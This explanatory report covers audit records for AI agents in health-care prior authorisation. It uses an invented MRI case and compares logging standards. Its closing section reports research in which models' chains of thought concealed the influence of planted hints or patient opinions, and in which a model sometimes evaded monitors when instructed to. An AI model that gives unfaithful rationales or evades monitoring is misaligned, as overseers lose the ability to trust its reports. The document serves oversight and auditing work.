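# Audit trails, spending limits and activity logs for AI agents in regulated work

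## What AI agents do in regulated work, and what an audit trail is

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, with limited human approval of each step. An audit trail is a log that an organisation keeps so that someone who didn't make the log can later establish who did what, when and on whose authority. Hospitals, insurers and banks kept audit trails of their employees' actions long before they had agents. Agents now do some of the same work, such as sending insurance requests, routing messages and arranging follow-up care. The organisations that run them still have to account for those actions to patients, auditors and regulators.

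### Agents and tool calls

Definitions of an agent vary. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that proposes a classification of agents, defines an agent as a system that keeps its state between interactions, plans several steps towards a goal set by a user, uses external tools to carry out the plan, and can act without a person approving each step. By this definition, a chatbot with neither tools nor lasting state is not an agent. The distinction is less clear in practice because some chatbots can use tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can access a user's Google Drive once the user enables a tool for it.

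An agent works in a loop of gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome, according to the glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Each action is a tool call, a single request to another system, such as to read a chart or submit a form. The most tightly constrained type in the survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) is a predefined, structured call to an application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program sends requests to another. The model produces the tool's name and the values to go with it, such as a patient number and a document type, and ordinary software runs the request and returns the result. Tool calls help with record-keeping because each is a discrete event with a sender, a recipient and definite contents, which software can log without interpreting the model's prose.

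An agent's tools determine what it can do. *How are AI agents used?* points out that how independently an agent acts depends on how its owner has configured it. Two clinics could therefore buy the same product and run it quite differently. Most agents are not fully autonomous, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and scales.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) provides one such scale, which separates drafting from acting fairly precisely. At level A1, a system can analyse, recommend and propose, but cannot itself cause a consequential effect. At A2, it can act once a person has approved, and at A3, it can act alone within the limits of its authority. A tool that only drafts text belongs at A1, because the text changes nothing until somebody uses it. An agent that submits a form belongs at A2 or A3, depending on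 whether a person has to approve the submission first.

### How prior authorisation works

Prior authorisation is an insurer's decision, before treatment, on whether it will cover a service. Payers (the insurers and public programmes that pay for care) use it to limit spending and discourage unnecessary care. It differs from claims review, which usually happens after treatment and determines whether the insurer will pay and how much.

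The provider's side begins when a clinician recommends a treatment. *Prior Authorization Application Programming Interface Workflow*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid, describes an electronic version of the process in nine steps. The provider's record system queries the payer's system to find out whether the service needs approval and which documents the payer requires. The provider then gathers the evidence. Software can fill in the payer's questionnaire from the patient's electronic health record, and the provider reviews and confirms the information before submitting the request. The payer reviews the request and returns a decision. Until then, the provider can check the request's status, update it or cancel it.

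The opening check takes work because payers' rules differ so much. *Administrative AI* (2026), the Peterson Health Technology Institute's (PHTI) account of a workshop it held with health systems, insurers and developers, cites a count of more than 5,000 procedure codes that require prior authorisation across four large US insurers. All four require it for only 3% of those codes. PHTI also reports that 40% of transactions are automated and that much of the rest still goes by phone and fax. Heath's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reported in November that one payer in ten was completely ready for the federal requirements due on 1 January 2027.

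On the payer's side, software usually sorts the requests first, approving the simple ones and referring the others to a clinician. If the payer does not fully approve a request, it may ask for more documents, approve part of the request, or refuse it. A partial or full refusal is an adverse determination. MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report to the US Congress, separates administrative denials (the plan does not cover the service, the provider is outside the network, the form is incomplete) from denials of requests that do not meet the plan's criteria for medical necessity.

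The states and plans that MACPAC interviewed consistently said that their tools do not deny care and that a human reviews every adverse determination, although one state lets its system reject requests for administrative reasons and tells the provider to resubmit. These are the operators' own accounts. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, an executive at a company that handles billing for providers, says the software determines which cases reach a clinician, and so which cases risk denial. She speaks for the providers' side of the business and gives no denial figures. Both accounts can be true, and anyone reconstructing a refusal would want to know how the software sorted the case as well as who signed off on the decision.

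A patient, or the provider on the patient's behalf, may appeal a denial. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that the appeal goes first to the insurer, and that people with private coverage can then ask for an external review by an independent body. Few denials are appealed, and the best counts come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that provide Medicare coverage. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), insurers denied 7.7% of requests in full or in part that year. Patients and providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers wholly or partly overturned 80.7% of those they appealed. KFF notes that a reversal could mean the insurer should have approved the request at the start, or that the original request lacked a required document. Telling these cases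 apart requires knowing exactly what the provider first sent.

In the American Medical Association's (AMA) 2025 survey of 1,000 practising physicians, practices completed an average of 40 prior authorisations per physician per week, which took physicians and their staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes a request. Two in five physicians employ staff who work only on prior authorisations. PHTI cites an estimate that each submission cycle costs the provider $20 to $30 and the health plan $40 to $50.

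The AMA campaigns for reform of prior authorisation, and its figures come from physicians' own reports. Nearly a third of its respondents said that insurers often or always deny their requests. That is hard to reconcile with a denial rate of 7.7%, though the survey covers all kinds of insurance and records impressions rather than counts. Insurers' trade associations claim that insurers have cut prior authorisations by 11%, or 6.5 million, since a 2025 pledge, according to TechTarget's *Major payers say they cut prior authorizations by 11%*.

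### Notes, prior authorisation and care coordination

Health care organisations use language models for three kinds of administrative work that differ in who sees the output before it takes effect.

The most familiar task is drafting notes. An ambient scribe listens to a consultation and writes a draft for the medical record. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for clinical and operational leaders, places it at the advisory end of its spectrum. The draft has no standing until the clinician reviews it and attests to it. If the scribe records a dose incorrectly, the clinician has a chance to correct the error before anyone relies on the note.

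In prior authorisation, whether a person checks the agent's output before it is sent depends on the set-up. In the CMS workflow, a provider confirms the extracted information first. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* also describes agents that submit requests through an API without a clinician reviewing each case, while staff receive alerts about exceptions and read the logs afterwards. Its table of controls makes human review optional for low-risk requests. Without a check before submission, the payer is the first to see the output, and a mistake reaches another organisation's system before anyone at the practice knows about it. However, the agent only submits a request, and the payer still decides on coverage.

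Care coordination means arranging referrals, appointments, tests and follow-up across several providers. There is no single point at which a form is submitted, so there is no obvious place to require a signature. The closest tools in *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* manage a clinician's inbox by routing messages, drafting replies and, in some configurations, sending them. The guide recommends that a clinician attest to any draft addressed to a patient but treats review of routing as optional. Depending on the task, the first person to see the agent's work could be the clinician, a scheduler at another clinic, or the patient who receives an appointment. A message sent to the wrong queue may go unseen for some time. Investigators will depend more on the record when an agent's action goes further before a person sees it.

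### The lumbar MRI case

An invented case puts these pieces together. Mr Doyle, aged 52, has had low back pain for three months, with pain down his left leg. Dr Keane, who treats him at an orthopaedic practice, orders an MRI scan of the lumbar spine. Mr Doyle's insurer will cover the scan if the chart documents at least six weeks of physiotherapy or similar treatment in the past six months, and an examination in the past 30 days. (These criteria are invented as well. Real ones vary between insurers.) The practice runs an agent that starts work when a physician places an imaging order:

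1. It reads the order and Mr Doyle's chart.
2. It asks the insurer's system whether the scan needs approval, and retrieves the criteria.
3. It assembles the evidence: Dr Keane's examination note, and a scanned letter from the outside clinic where Mr Doyle had physiotherapy.
4. It fills in the insurer's questionnaire, attaches the two documents and submits the request.
5. It checks the status each morning until a reply arrives, then passes the reply to the practice's staff.

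The practice permits the agent to read the charts of patients with an open imaging order and to submit imaging requests without staff approving each one. The agent may not place orders, change the chart or file an appeal. Such a permission, together with its limits, is called a delegated authority.

PHTI gives a nearly identical request, an MRI for documented lower back pain that meets the clinical criteria, as its example of a straightforward case that a payer could approve during the visit. It adds that nobody can reliably tell a straightforward request from a difficult one when it is submitted. The weak point in Mr Doyle's request is the scanned letter. It gives the date of his first session and the number of sessions but does not state that the treatment lasted six weeks, so the agent has to infer this.

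The practice has also set the agent a spending limit, which is a ceiling, enforced by software, on what an agent may use up, pay or commit. The agent uses up computing time with each call to the language model, might pay a fee for records from the physiotherapy clinic, and would commit the practice to a possible charge if it reserved a scanner slot with a cancellation fee. A spending limit differs from a permission because an agent may be allowed to request records and still run up an excessive bill by requesting them 400 times. According to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, value limits may apply even to a system that can only make proposals.

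### One event in four kinds of record

At 09:14 the agent opens the physiotherapy letter in Mr Doyle's chart. The practice could record that event in four ways, and people often use the names for them interchangeably.

| Record | What it holds about the event | What a reader can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Activity log: the time-ordered list of events a system records as it runs | 09:14:07, imaging agent, read, physiotherapy letter, patient 20417, success | The agent opened the letter, and when |
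| Trace: the linked log entries of one task | The same entry, joined to the step before it (retrieving the insurer's criteria) and the step after it (entering treatment dates on the questionnaire) | Where the reading fits in the work on the MRI request |
| Audit trail: a log for someone other than its maker | The same entry, with Dr Keane's order and the practice's permission to the agent, in storage where a later change would leave a sign | Who opened the letter, when and on whose authority |
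| Decision record: the facts, rules and versions in force when one decision was made | The letter as it stood at 09:14, the dates the agent took from it, the insurer's criteria that day, and the versions of the model and its instructions | The basis on which the agent judged that the request met the criteria |

An activity log exists mainly for the people who run the system, who may delete it after a few weeks or change its format without telling anyone. An audit trail differs from a log less in its amount of detail than in its purpose and safeguards, because outsiders must be able to rely on it even if they suspect the practice. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* calls for an agent's access to a chart to leave the same kind of entry as a clinician's, showing which agent opened which resource for which patient, at what time and with what result. That is a sound minimum for a log, but an audit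 trail must also record the person or organisation that authorised the agent.

A trace and a decision record are also easy to confuse. The trace shows the order of events, such as the agent reading the letter and then entering "six weeks" on the questionnaire. If the physiotherapy clinic sends a corrected letter the next day and the practice saves it over the original, the trace will still point to the same file, but a reviewer who opens it will find different dates. The decision record keeps the letter the agent read, or a verifiable copy of it, together with the decision to submit.

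## What the record of an agent's action should contain

The record of an agent's action should let an outsider answer six questions months later: what happened, which agent did it, for whom, with what information, under which rules, and with what result. The outsider may be an external reviewer hearing a patient's appeal, an auditor, or a new manager at the practice. They can't usefully ask the agent, because the vendor may have replaced the underlying model by then, and a model with no memory of the episode can't reliably reconstruct what happened. The practice therefore has to save the answers when the agent acts, in fields based on the six questions.

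### The field list

| Question | Fields | In the MRI case |
|---|---|---|
| What happened, and when? | Time; task; tool called, with its parameters; output | At 09:15 the agent submitted a request for imaging order 5531, with a completed questionnaire and two documents |
| Which agent did it? | Agent identity and version; model version; version of the instructions | The practice's imaging agent, release 3.4, with the model and instructions in use that morning |
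| For whom? | Delegated authority: who gave it, its limits and when it ends | Dr Keane's order, under the practice's standing permission for imaging requests |
| With what information? | Data read, with the version of each item | The examination note and the physiotherapy letter as they stood that morning |
| Under which rules? | Version of the payer's policy | The insurer's lumbar MRI criteria in force that day |
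| With what result? | Outcome; escalation; human action; cost | The insurer's system accepted the request, nobody at the practice reviewed it first, and the step used 11 cents of computing time |

The agent, the model and the instructions need separate version numbers because each can change independently. The instructions are the standing text that tells the model how to do its job. Suppose someone at the practice edits one line so that the agent estimates an unclear length of treatment instead of asking staff. The agent will now handle Mr Doyle's letter differently, although the vendor has not updated the software or the model. An investigator who has only the agent's version number will look for the fault in the wrong place.

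Output and outcome are also easily confused. The output is what the agent produced, here the completed questionnaire, and the outcome is what happened to it afterward. "Success" may mean that the insurer's system received the form, that the insurer approved the scan, or that the answers on the form were right. A log can usually confirm only that the system received the form.

If the field for human action is blank, a reader can't tell whether nobody reviewed the request or somebody reviewed it in another system that doesn't report to the log. The software should write "no review required" when a request doesn't need review. The record should also include the action's cost, because a monthly bill can't show which task incurred the charge.

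### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for such records. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Raza Sharif, of CyberSecAI Ltd, posted version 00 in March 2026 and version 01 in August. The draft lists its intended status as "Standards Track", but the IETF's page for version 00 lists it as an individual draft with no publication stream or intended status. It is one author's proposal and has no formal standing. Version 01 expires in February 2027, and according to the IETF's notice on every draft, it should be cited only as work in progress.

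Every record in the format must have twelve fields. Four fix its place in the sequence: identifiers for the record itself, the session (one run of the agent from start to finish) and the preceding record, and a hash of the preceding record, which helps reveal later changes. Two more identify the agent and its software version. Another two give the time of the event and whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. The last four are the type of action, its details, its outcome and a trust level.

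The trust level runs from L0, for an agent with no cryptographic identity, to L4, where both parties verify each other and monitoring is continuous. As Sharif defines them, these levels don't document how autonomously an agent operates, though he claims elsewhere in the draft that they do. An agent could prove its identity to the highest standard and still need a person's approval for every step.

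There are seven action types, and each has its own required details:

- **Tool call:** the tool's name and a hash of the parameters.
- **Tool response:** the tool's name, a hash of the reply, and the identifier of the call it answers.
- **Decision:** the kind of decision, such as "approve" or "classify". The rule applied and a hash of the agent's reasoning are optional.
- **Delegation:** the agent that receives the work, its trust level, and a hash of the task description.
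- **Escalation:** the reason, and the person or system that receives the case.
- **Error:** a code, a description, a category, and whether the agent can continue.
- **Lifecycle:** an event such as a start, a stop, a pause or a change of configuration.

The five outcomes are success, failure, timeout, denied and escalated. "Denied" means that a policy or permission check blocked the agent, not that an insurer denied a request. If Mr Doyle's insurer refuses the scan and the agent retrieves the refusal, the outcome of that step is "success".

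The main addition in version 01 is the field for when the software wrote the record. As Sharif explains, a log written after an action can conform to version 00 and still provide no evidence that a check came first. Version 01 therefore requires an advance record whenever a check blocks a decision or the agent refers one to a person. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, it also requires an advance record before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, and expects a second record afterwards. In an advance record, "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so anyone counting successful submissions has to filter by the new field to avoid counting some twice. The software that writes the record also fills in this field, so an auditor still needs an independent clock to confirm it.

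Of the six questions, the draft covers sequence best and "for whom" worst. The model's identity, the governing policy, the cost and any human override are optional, so a record can conform without them. No field names the person for whom the agent acts. In Sharif's worked example, six records cover a payment agent's transfer of £500: the agent starts a session, sends a sanctions query, receives the answer, approves the payment, makes it, and closes the session. A reader can see that the sanctions check came back clear and which payment policy applied, but not who asked for the transfer or who received the money, because the format replaces the parameters with a hash. The £500 appears in the field for the action's estimated cost, where it looks the same as a £500 bill for computing time.

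### How other standards compare

Scientists, developers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 produced a much broader statement, with auditability as one of its ten principles for managing agents. Under this principle, authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards, and developers should log inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and outcomes. They should also log how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. Logging this reasoning does not establish that it is reliable.

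The Singapore principle thus calls for recording more of the content than Sharif's format allows. It also asks developers to build an interface where users can inspect what an agent did for them. A companion principle on identity fills the largest gap in Sharif's format by requiring organisations to establish on whose behalf an agent acted and with what authorisation. However, the Singapore text sets no field names or required values, so two vendors could both follow it and produce logs that no single tool can read.

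Hospitals already have a format for part of the job. FHIR, a standard from the health-data organisation HL7, defines how systems exchange pieces of a health record, and two of its record types matter here. AuditEvent describes an event, such as somebody opening a chart: the time, the kind of action, the participants, the system that reported it, the items involved and the outcome. Provenance describes where a piece of data came from, including its sources and who produced it. It has a field for the party on whose behalf a participant acted, which is exactly what Sharif's format lacks. (FHIR calls every participant an "agent", whether it is a nurse, a hospital or a program, so a search for "agent" in these records will not find the AI systems.)

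FHIR's designers had people and conventional software in mind. A practice can describe its AI agent as a device with a version number, but neither record type has a dedicated field for the model's instructions or the cost of a step. The policy field in AuditEvent holds the rule that permitted access to the data, not an insurer's coverage criteria.

OpenTelemetry is an open software engineering standard for how programs report their own activity, and engineers use it to find faults and delays. Its conventions for generative AI include fields for the model requested, the model that responded, the agent, the tool, and the number of tokens (the fragments of text by which vendors usually bill). They also include fields for the full instructions, messages and tool results, but advise developers to leave these off by default because the contents may be sensitive. The maintainers label the conventions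 as still in development, so field names may change.

| Field | Agent Audit Trail, version 01 | FHIR AuditEvent and Provenance | OpenTelemetry's AI conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Mandatory | Yes, as a participant | Yes |
| Model version | Optional | No dedicated field; can go in the device's description | Yes |
| Instructions | Hash of the configuration, recommended at the start of a session | No dedicated field | Full text, off by default |
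| Person the agent acts for | None | Yes, in Provenance | None |
| Data read | Optional hash | Reference to the item, which can include its version | Content, off by default |
| Payer's policy | Optional reference | No dedicated field; can go in as a source document | None |
| Human action | Optional, for interventions and overrides | Yes, with the person as a participant | None |
| Cost | Optional estimate | None | Token counts |

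No column is complete. A practice that already runs FHIR would probably do best to record chart access and document origins there, take the step-by-step trace from OpenTelemetry, and add its own fields for delegated authority and the payer's policy. The same task number has to appear in all of them, or nobody will be able to join the records.

### Identity and shared accounts

Recording an agent's identity is useful only if no other program or person shares that identity. Many organisations give software a service account, which is a login for a program rather than a person, and let several programs share it. Suppose the practice's imaging agent, a nightly billing script and two members of staff all use an account named "imaging-service". If the chart system logs that imaging-service opened Mr Doyle's physiotherapy letter at 09:14:07, any of the four could have done it. More detailed logging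 in the chart system won't help, because it identifies users only by their login.

Letting the agent use a clinician's login is worse, because the log then names the wrong party, and Dr Keane would appear to have opened charts while she was in theatre. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, a commentary on US government systems, points out that such a log can't show whether the employee acted, the agent acted for the employee, or the agent took an unexpected route to finish its task.

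NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US government's standards agency, reports that people commonly share their own credentials with agents because it is the quickest way to get the agents working. This undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that a party can't credibly deny an action later, which the post calls a core requirement when organisations share health information or move money. The post also warns against long-lived API keys, the fixed codes that programs present to gain access. A key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who copies it can use it. NIST proposes giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and binding them to the user or system that operates the agent.

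There is less agreement on how long an agent's identifier should last. Sharif wants one that survives restarts. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) recommends a short-lived one, tied to verifiable facts such as a signature of the agent's current code and model, which other systems check at every critical operation. A lasting identifier lets an auditor find everything the imaging agent did in a year, while a short-lived one shows which code was running at 09:14 and is less useful to a thief. The record can hold both, and a practice that keeps only short-lived identifiers will need a register that links them to the agent.

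### Tracing authority from one agent to another

Identity establishes who acted, but authority has to be traced separately, which is harder when one agent hands work to another. Suppose the imaging agent can't tell how long Mr Doyle's physiotherapy lasted, so it asks a second agent, which handles records requests, to get the session dates from the outside clinic. The clinic later asks why it received the request.

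An investigator works backwards from the clinic's log, which should identify the records agent. The records agent's log should show that the imaging agent gave it the task, limited to session dates for patient 20417, for order 5531, today only. The imaging agent's log should show its own authority, which comes from the practice's standing permission and applies because Dr Keane placed an order. At each link, the investigator checks that the party granting the authority held it and that the limits stayed the same or became narrower. For example, the imaging agent can't authorise another agent to file an appeal, because it may not file appeals itself.

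The chain breaks if any log omits the previous link. It also breaks, less noticeably, if the records agent uses its own general permission to request records from any clinic. Every step would then be valid on its own, but nothing would connect the request to Mr Doyle's scan.

In Sharif's format, the delegation record must name the receiving agent and may include limits on the task. If the agents work in parallel, the second one gets its own session, and the first one's log must refer to it. An investigator can therefore trace the work from agent to agent, but not from the first agent back to Dr Keane. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, still under development, that would address this by carrying the authorisation details along the whole chain of people and agents, so that permission narrows at each handover.

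### NIST's concept paper and what followed

In February 2026 Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed that NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) build a demonstration of how existing identity standards can work for agents. They list five areas of interest:

- identifying agents, so that access systems can tell them from people;
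- controlling what agents may do;
- linking agents to specific users, so that somebody remains accountable for what they do;
- logging each action against the identity of the agent that took it;
- tracking where an agent's prompts and input data came from.

Companies already use most of the candidate standards. OAuth, for example, lets a person grant a program limited access without handing over a password, and SPIFFE issues cryptographic identities to running programs. On records, however, Booth and colleagues only ask questions: how to make agents log their actions and intent verifiably, how to bind those actions back to a human authorisation, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task.

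The suggested use cases are office work, security and software development, and none comes from health care. The first phase also concentrates on agents inside one enterprise and excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Mr Doyle's prior authorisation request goes from the practice to the insurer, and the practice's agent is external to the insurer, so even a successful demonstration would leave the insurer's half of the problem unsolved.

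The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST drew on them in its August post. FedScoop reports that in September the NCCoE outlined a demonstration in a software development setting. On 27 October NIST published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In Biometric Update's summary, every agent should be treated as an accountable identity, distinct from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and its actions should be recorded in a tamper-evident trail that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet.

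NCCoE plans to publish a practice guide with worked implementations. For now, its project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and the centre is still inviting feedback. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term a September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use for AI.) NIST and two security agencies also issued ten voluntary practices for AI incidents in October, but these are for developers training and evaluating frontier models, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. None of this material gives a medical practice a finished federal specification for an agent's audit record.

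### The lumbar MRI case in eight records

The table shows what the practice's audit trail might hold for Mr Doyle's request. It uses Sharif's action types where they fit, merges each tool call with its response, and leaves out the reading of Dr Keane's examination note. Every record also includes the agent's identifier, the task number and the cost of the step.

| Record | Type | Event | Information, rules and authority kept | Outcome |
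|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3 March, 09:12:40 | Lifecycle | The agent starts work on order 5531 for patient 20417 | Dr Keane's order; standing permission, version 7; versions of the agent, model and instructions | Success |
| 2. 09:12:58 | Tool call | It asks the insurer whether the scan needs approval and retrieves the criteria | Copy of the lumbar MRI criteria, version 2.1, in force since 1 January | Success: the scan needs approval |
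| 3. 09:14:07 | Tool call | It reads the physiotherapy letter | Copy of the letter as it stood: first session on 12 January, eight sessions | Success |
| 4. 09:14:31 | Decision | It enters "six weeks" on the questionnaire | Assumption of one session a week; instructions, version 12, which allow an estimate | Success |
| 5. 09:15:20 | Decision, written before the action | It checks whether it may submit without staff approval | Standing permission, version 7, which allows this for imaging requests | Success: it may proceed |
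| 6. 09:15:24 | Tool call | It submits the request | Exact copy of the questionnaire and both attachments; the insurer's receipt number | Success: the insurer's system received it |
| 7. 5 March, 08:00:12 | Escalation | It finds a refusal and passes it to staff | The insurer's reason: the chart does not document six weeks of treatment | Escalated |
| 8. 5 March, 10:25:00 | Human action | Ms Reyes, who handles authorisations, asks the physiotherapy clinic for the session dates | The refusal; her authority to request records and file appeals | Awaiting a reply |

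Record 4 explains the refusal. Eight weekly sessions from 12 January would take seven weeks, ending on 2 March. At two sessions a week, the treatment would have ended in under four weeks. The letter fits either schedule, and the agent chose the one that met the criterion. A reviewer who reads records 3 and 4 together can see that "six weeks" was an estimate and that the practice's instructions permitted it. Without record 4, a reviewer could think the agent had copied the answer from the letter.

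Record 8 doesn't fit Sharif's format well. All seven of his action types describe things an agent does, and his optional field for people covers interventions in an agent's action. Ms Reyes is taking the next step in the case rather than overriding the agent, and her step belongs in the trail as much as the agent's does.

### When the policy version is missing

Suppose record 2 held only the words "criteria retrieved, success". On 1 April the insurer raises its requirement from six weeks of treatment to eight. Mr Doyle's appeal reaches an external reviewer in July, and she looks up the criteria on the insurer's website, which now lists eight weeks. Because the request reported only six, the agent appears to have sent a request that was bound to fail, and the practice has no evidence to show otherwise.

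The gap can also hide a real mistake. If the agent had worked from a copy of the criteria it saved the previous year, the record would look the same.

A reviewer who has only the version number of the criteria depends on the insurer, the other party to the dispute, to supply the document. A saved copy removes that dependence. The practice should also keep the date the criteria took effect and the time the agent retrieved them, since an insurer may change its policy between receiving a request and deciding it. Only the insurer's records can establish which version its staff or software applied on 5 March.

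### When the log holds only hashes

Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record, largely for privacy. The record holds hashes instead, and an organisation that wants to keep the originals must store them in a separate system with its own access controls. This arrangement works only if someone keeps the originals.

Suppose record 3 contains a hash of the physiotherapy letter but no copy, and the practice has since saved a corrected letter over the original. If the physiotherapy clinic still has the original file, the reviewer can compute its hash and compare it with the one in the log. A match shows that the agent read this letter, provided that nobody has altered the log. If the clinic kept only the corrected version, the hashes will differ. She will then know that the agent read something else, but she cannot find out what, because she cannot reconstruct a letter from its hash.

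A hash mismatch is weak evidence even when the right document survives, because the hash depends on the exact file. If the clinic prints the original letter and scans it again, the scan will have a different hash even though the words are the same.

The questionnaire is easier to verify than the letter, because the insurer received a copy that the practice can check against the hash in record 6. The agent's working notes and the instructions in force on 3 March never left the practice or its vendor. If neither kept them, there is nothing to check against the hashes in the log.

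## How far recorded reasons and human sign-offs can be trusted

An agent's record contains observations and assertions. An observation is an event that a system registered as it happened, such as a form leaving the practice at 14:02. An assertion is a claim made by an agent or a person, such as "the patient meets the criteria" or "I reviewed this request". Even an accurate log of an assertion proves only that somebody made it.

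Record 6 in Mr Doyle's case is an observation. The practice's software sent the request at 09:15:24, and a reviewer can confirm this with the insurer, which issued a receipt number. Record 4 contains both an observation and an assertion. The software recorded the agent entering "six weeks" on the questionnaire, while the agent asserted that Mr Doyle had attended once a week. Storing the record more securely would not show whether that assumption was correct. Any evidence for it would be in the physiotherapy clinic's appointment book, so Ms Reyes asked for the session dates.

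Observations can be wrong as well. A clock may run slow, or a program may log "sent" just before the connection fails. But another system usually took part in the event and has its own entry to compare. Claims about an agent's reasoning, or about how carefully a reviewer read a file, need a different sort of evidence because no other system took part in either. Labeling each field with its source (system, agent or person) helps auditors avoid mistaking an agent's account of a chart for the chart itself.

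### Which version of the reasoning the log holds

Many current models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. It reads like an explanation, so a practice might log it as the reason for a decision. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the raw text, a provider's summary of it, and the explanation that a user sees. A summary may leave out hesitation and backtracking that a reviewer would want to know about, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

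The practice may not be able to choose whether it records a model's raw reasoning or only a summary. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems while they run, reports that OpenAI's reasoning models expose only summaries, while Anthropic offers a setting that returns the raw text. The practice should therefore note in the record which version it holds.

Even a model's raw reasoning text may be a poor guide to how it reached its answer. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. They can't easily observe that computation, so most test faithfulness indirectly.

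### Tests with planted hints

In the best-known test, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint added, such as an expert's supposed opinion or an answer key hidden in the formatting. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so the detail in a rationale is not evidence that it is honest.

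Both models are now old. Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases that he could score. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. Models acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when it was that they had given the same answer in an earlier conversation. An agent that can see its own previous submission for a patient is in a similar position.

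These percentages depend heavily on the method, so no single figure can serve as a general measure of how reliable recorded reasoning is. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly double the earlier one. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. His two scoring methods also produced different scores for Qwen3.5-27B, 68.3% and 98.9%.

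Young also ran a rougher keyword search on the chain of thought and the final answer separately. About 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A practice that logs only the agent's final explanation could lose most of these admissions.

Medical questions produce similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The models chose the wrong answer in 74% to 85% of cases. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two models' almost never did. The hint was blunt ("the correct answer is option B"), and real charts rarely contain anything like it. However, *Chain-of-Thought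 Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without planted hints.

### GPT-6 Astra

Newer models can be harder to check than older ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, acknowledges that the model's monitorability is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually a second model, can detect what a model did or what influenced it.

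OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra reasoned for longer, but it remained on a set of health questions where OpenAI had introduced a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, while the chain of thought gave what looked like an independent rationale.

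That result matters for prior authorisation, where a chart often includes what the patient or the referring doctor hopes for. Astra's final answers to the same questions did mention the opinion more often than Sol's, the opposite of what one might expect from Young's results. Monitors given only Astra's actions and outputs also did better than they had with Sol. A practice would do well to keep both the reasoning and the final answer.

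OpenAI says its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra sometimes succeeded. It also says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions. But the health-question result came from tests without that instruction.

Astra uses a looped transformer, which reuses the same layers of the network several times. Fortune (2026) reports that several AI safety experts fear other companies will take the technique further, until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. A practice whose audits depend on readable reasoning could lose that evidence when its vendor changes models.

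### Why log the reasoning anyway

The reasoning is still worth keeping. In OpenAI's evaluations, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors with access only to actions. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites other evaluations in which most current frontier models were fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Chains of thought are also hard to recover later, because rerunning the model may produce different text.

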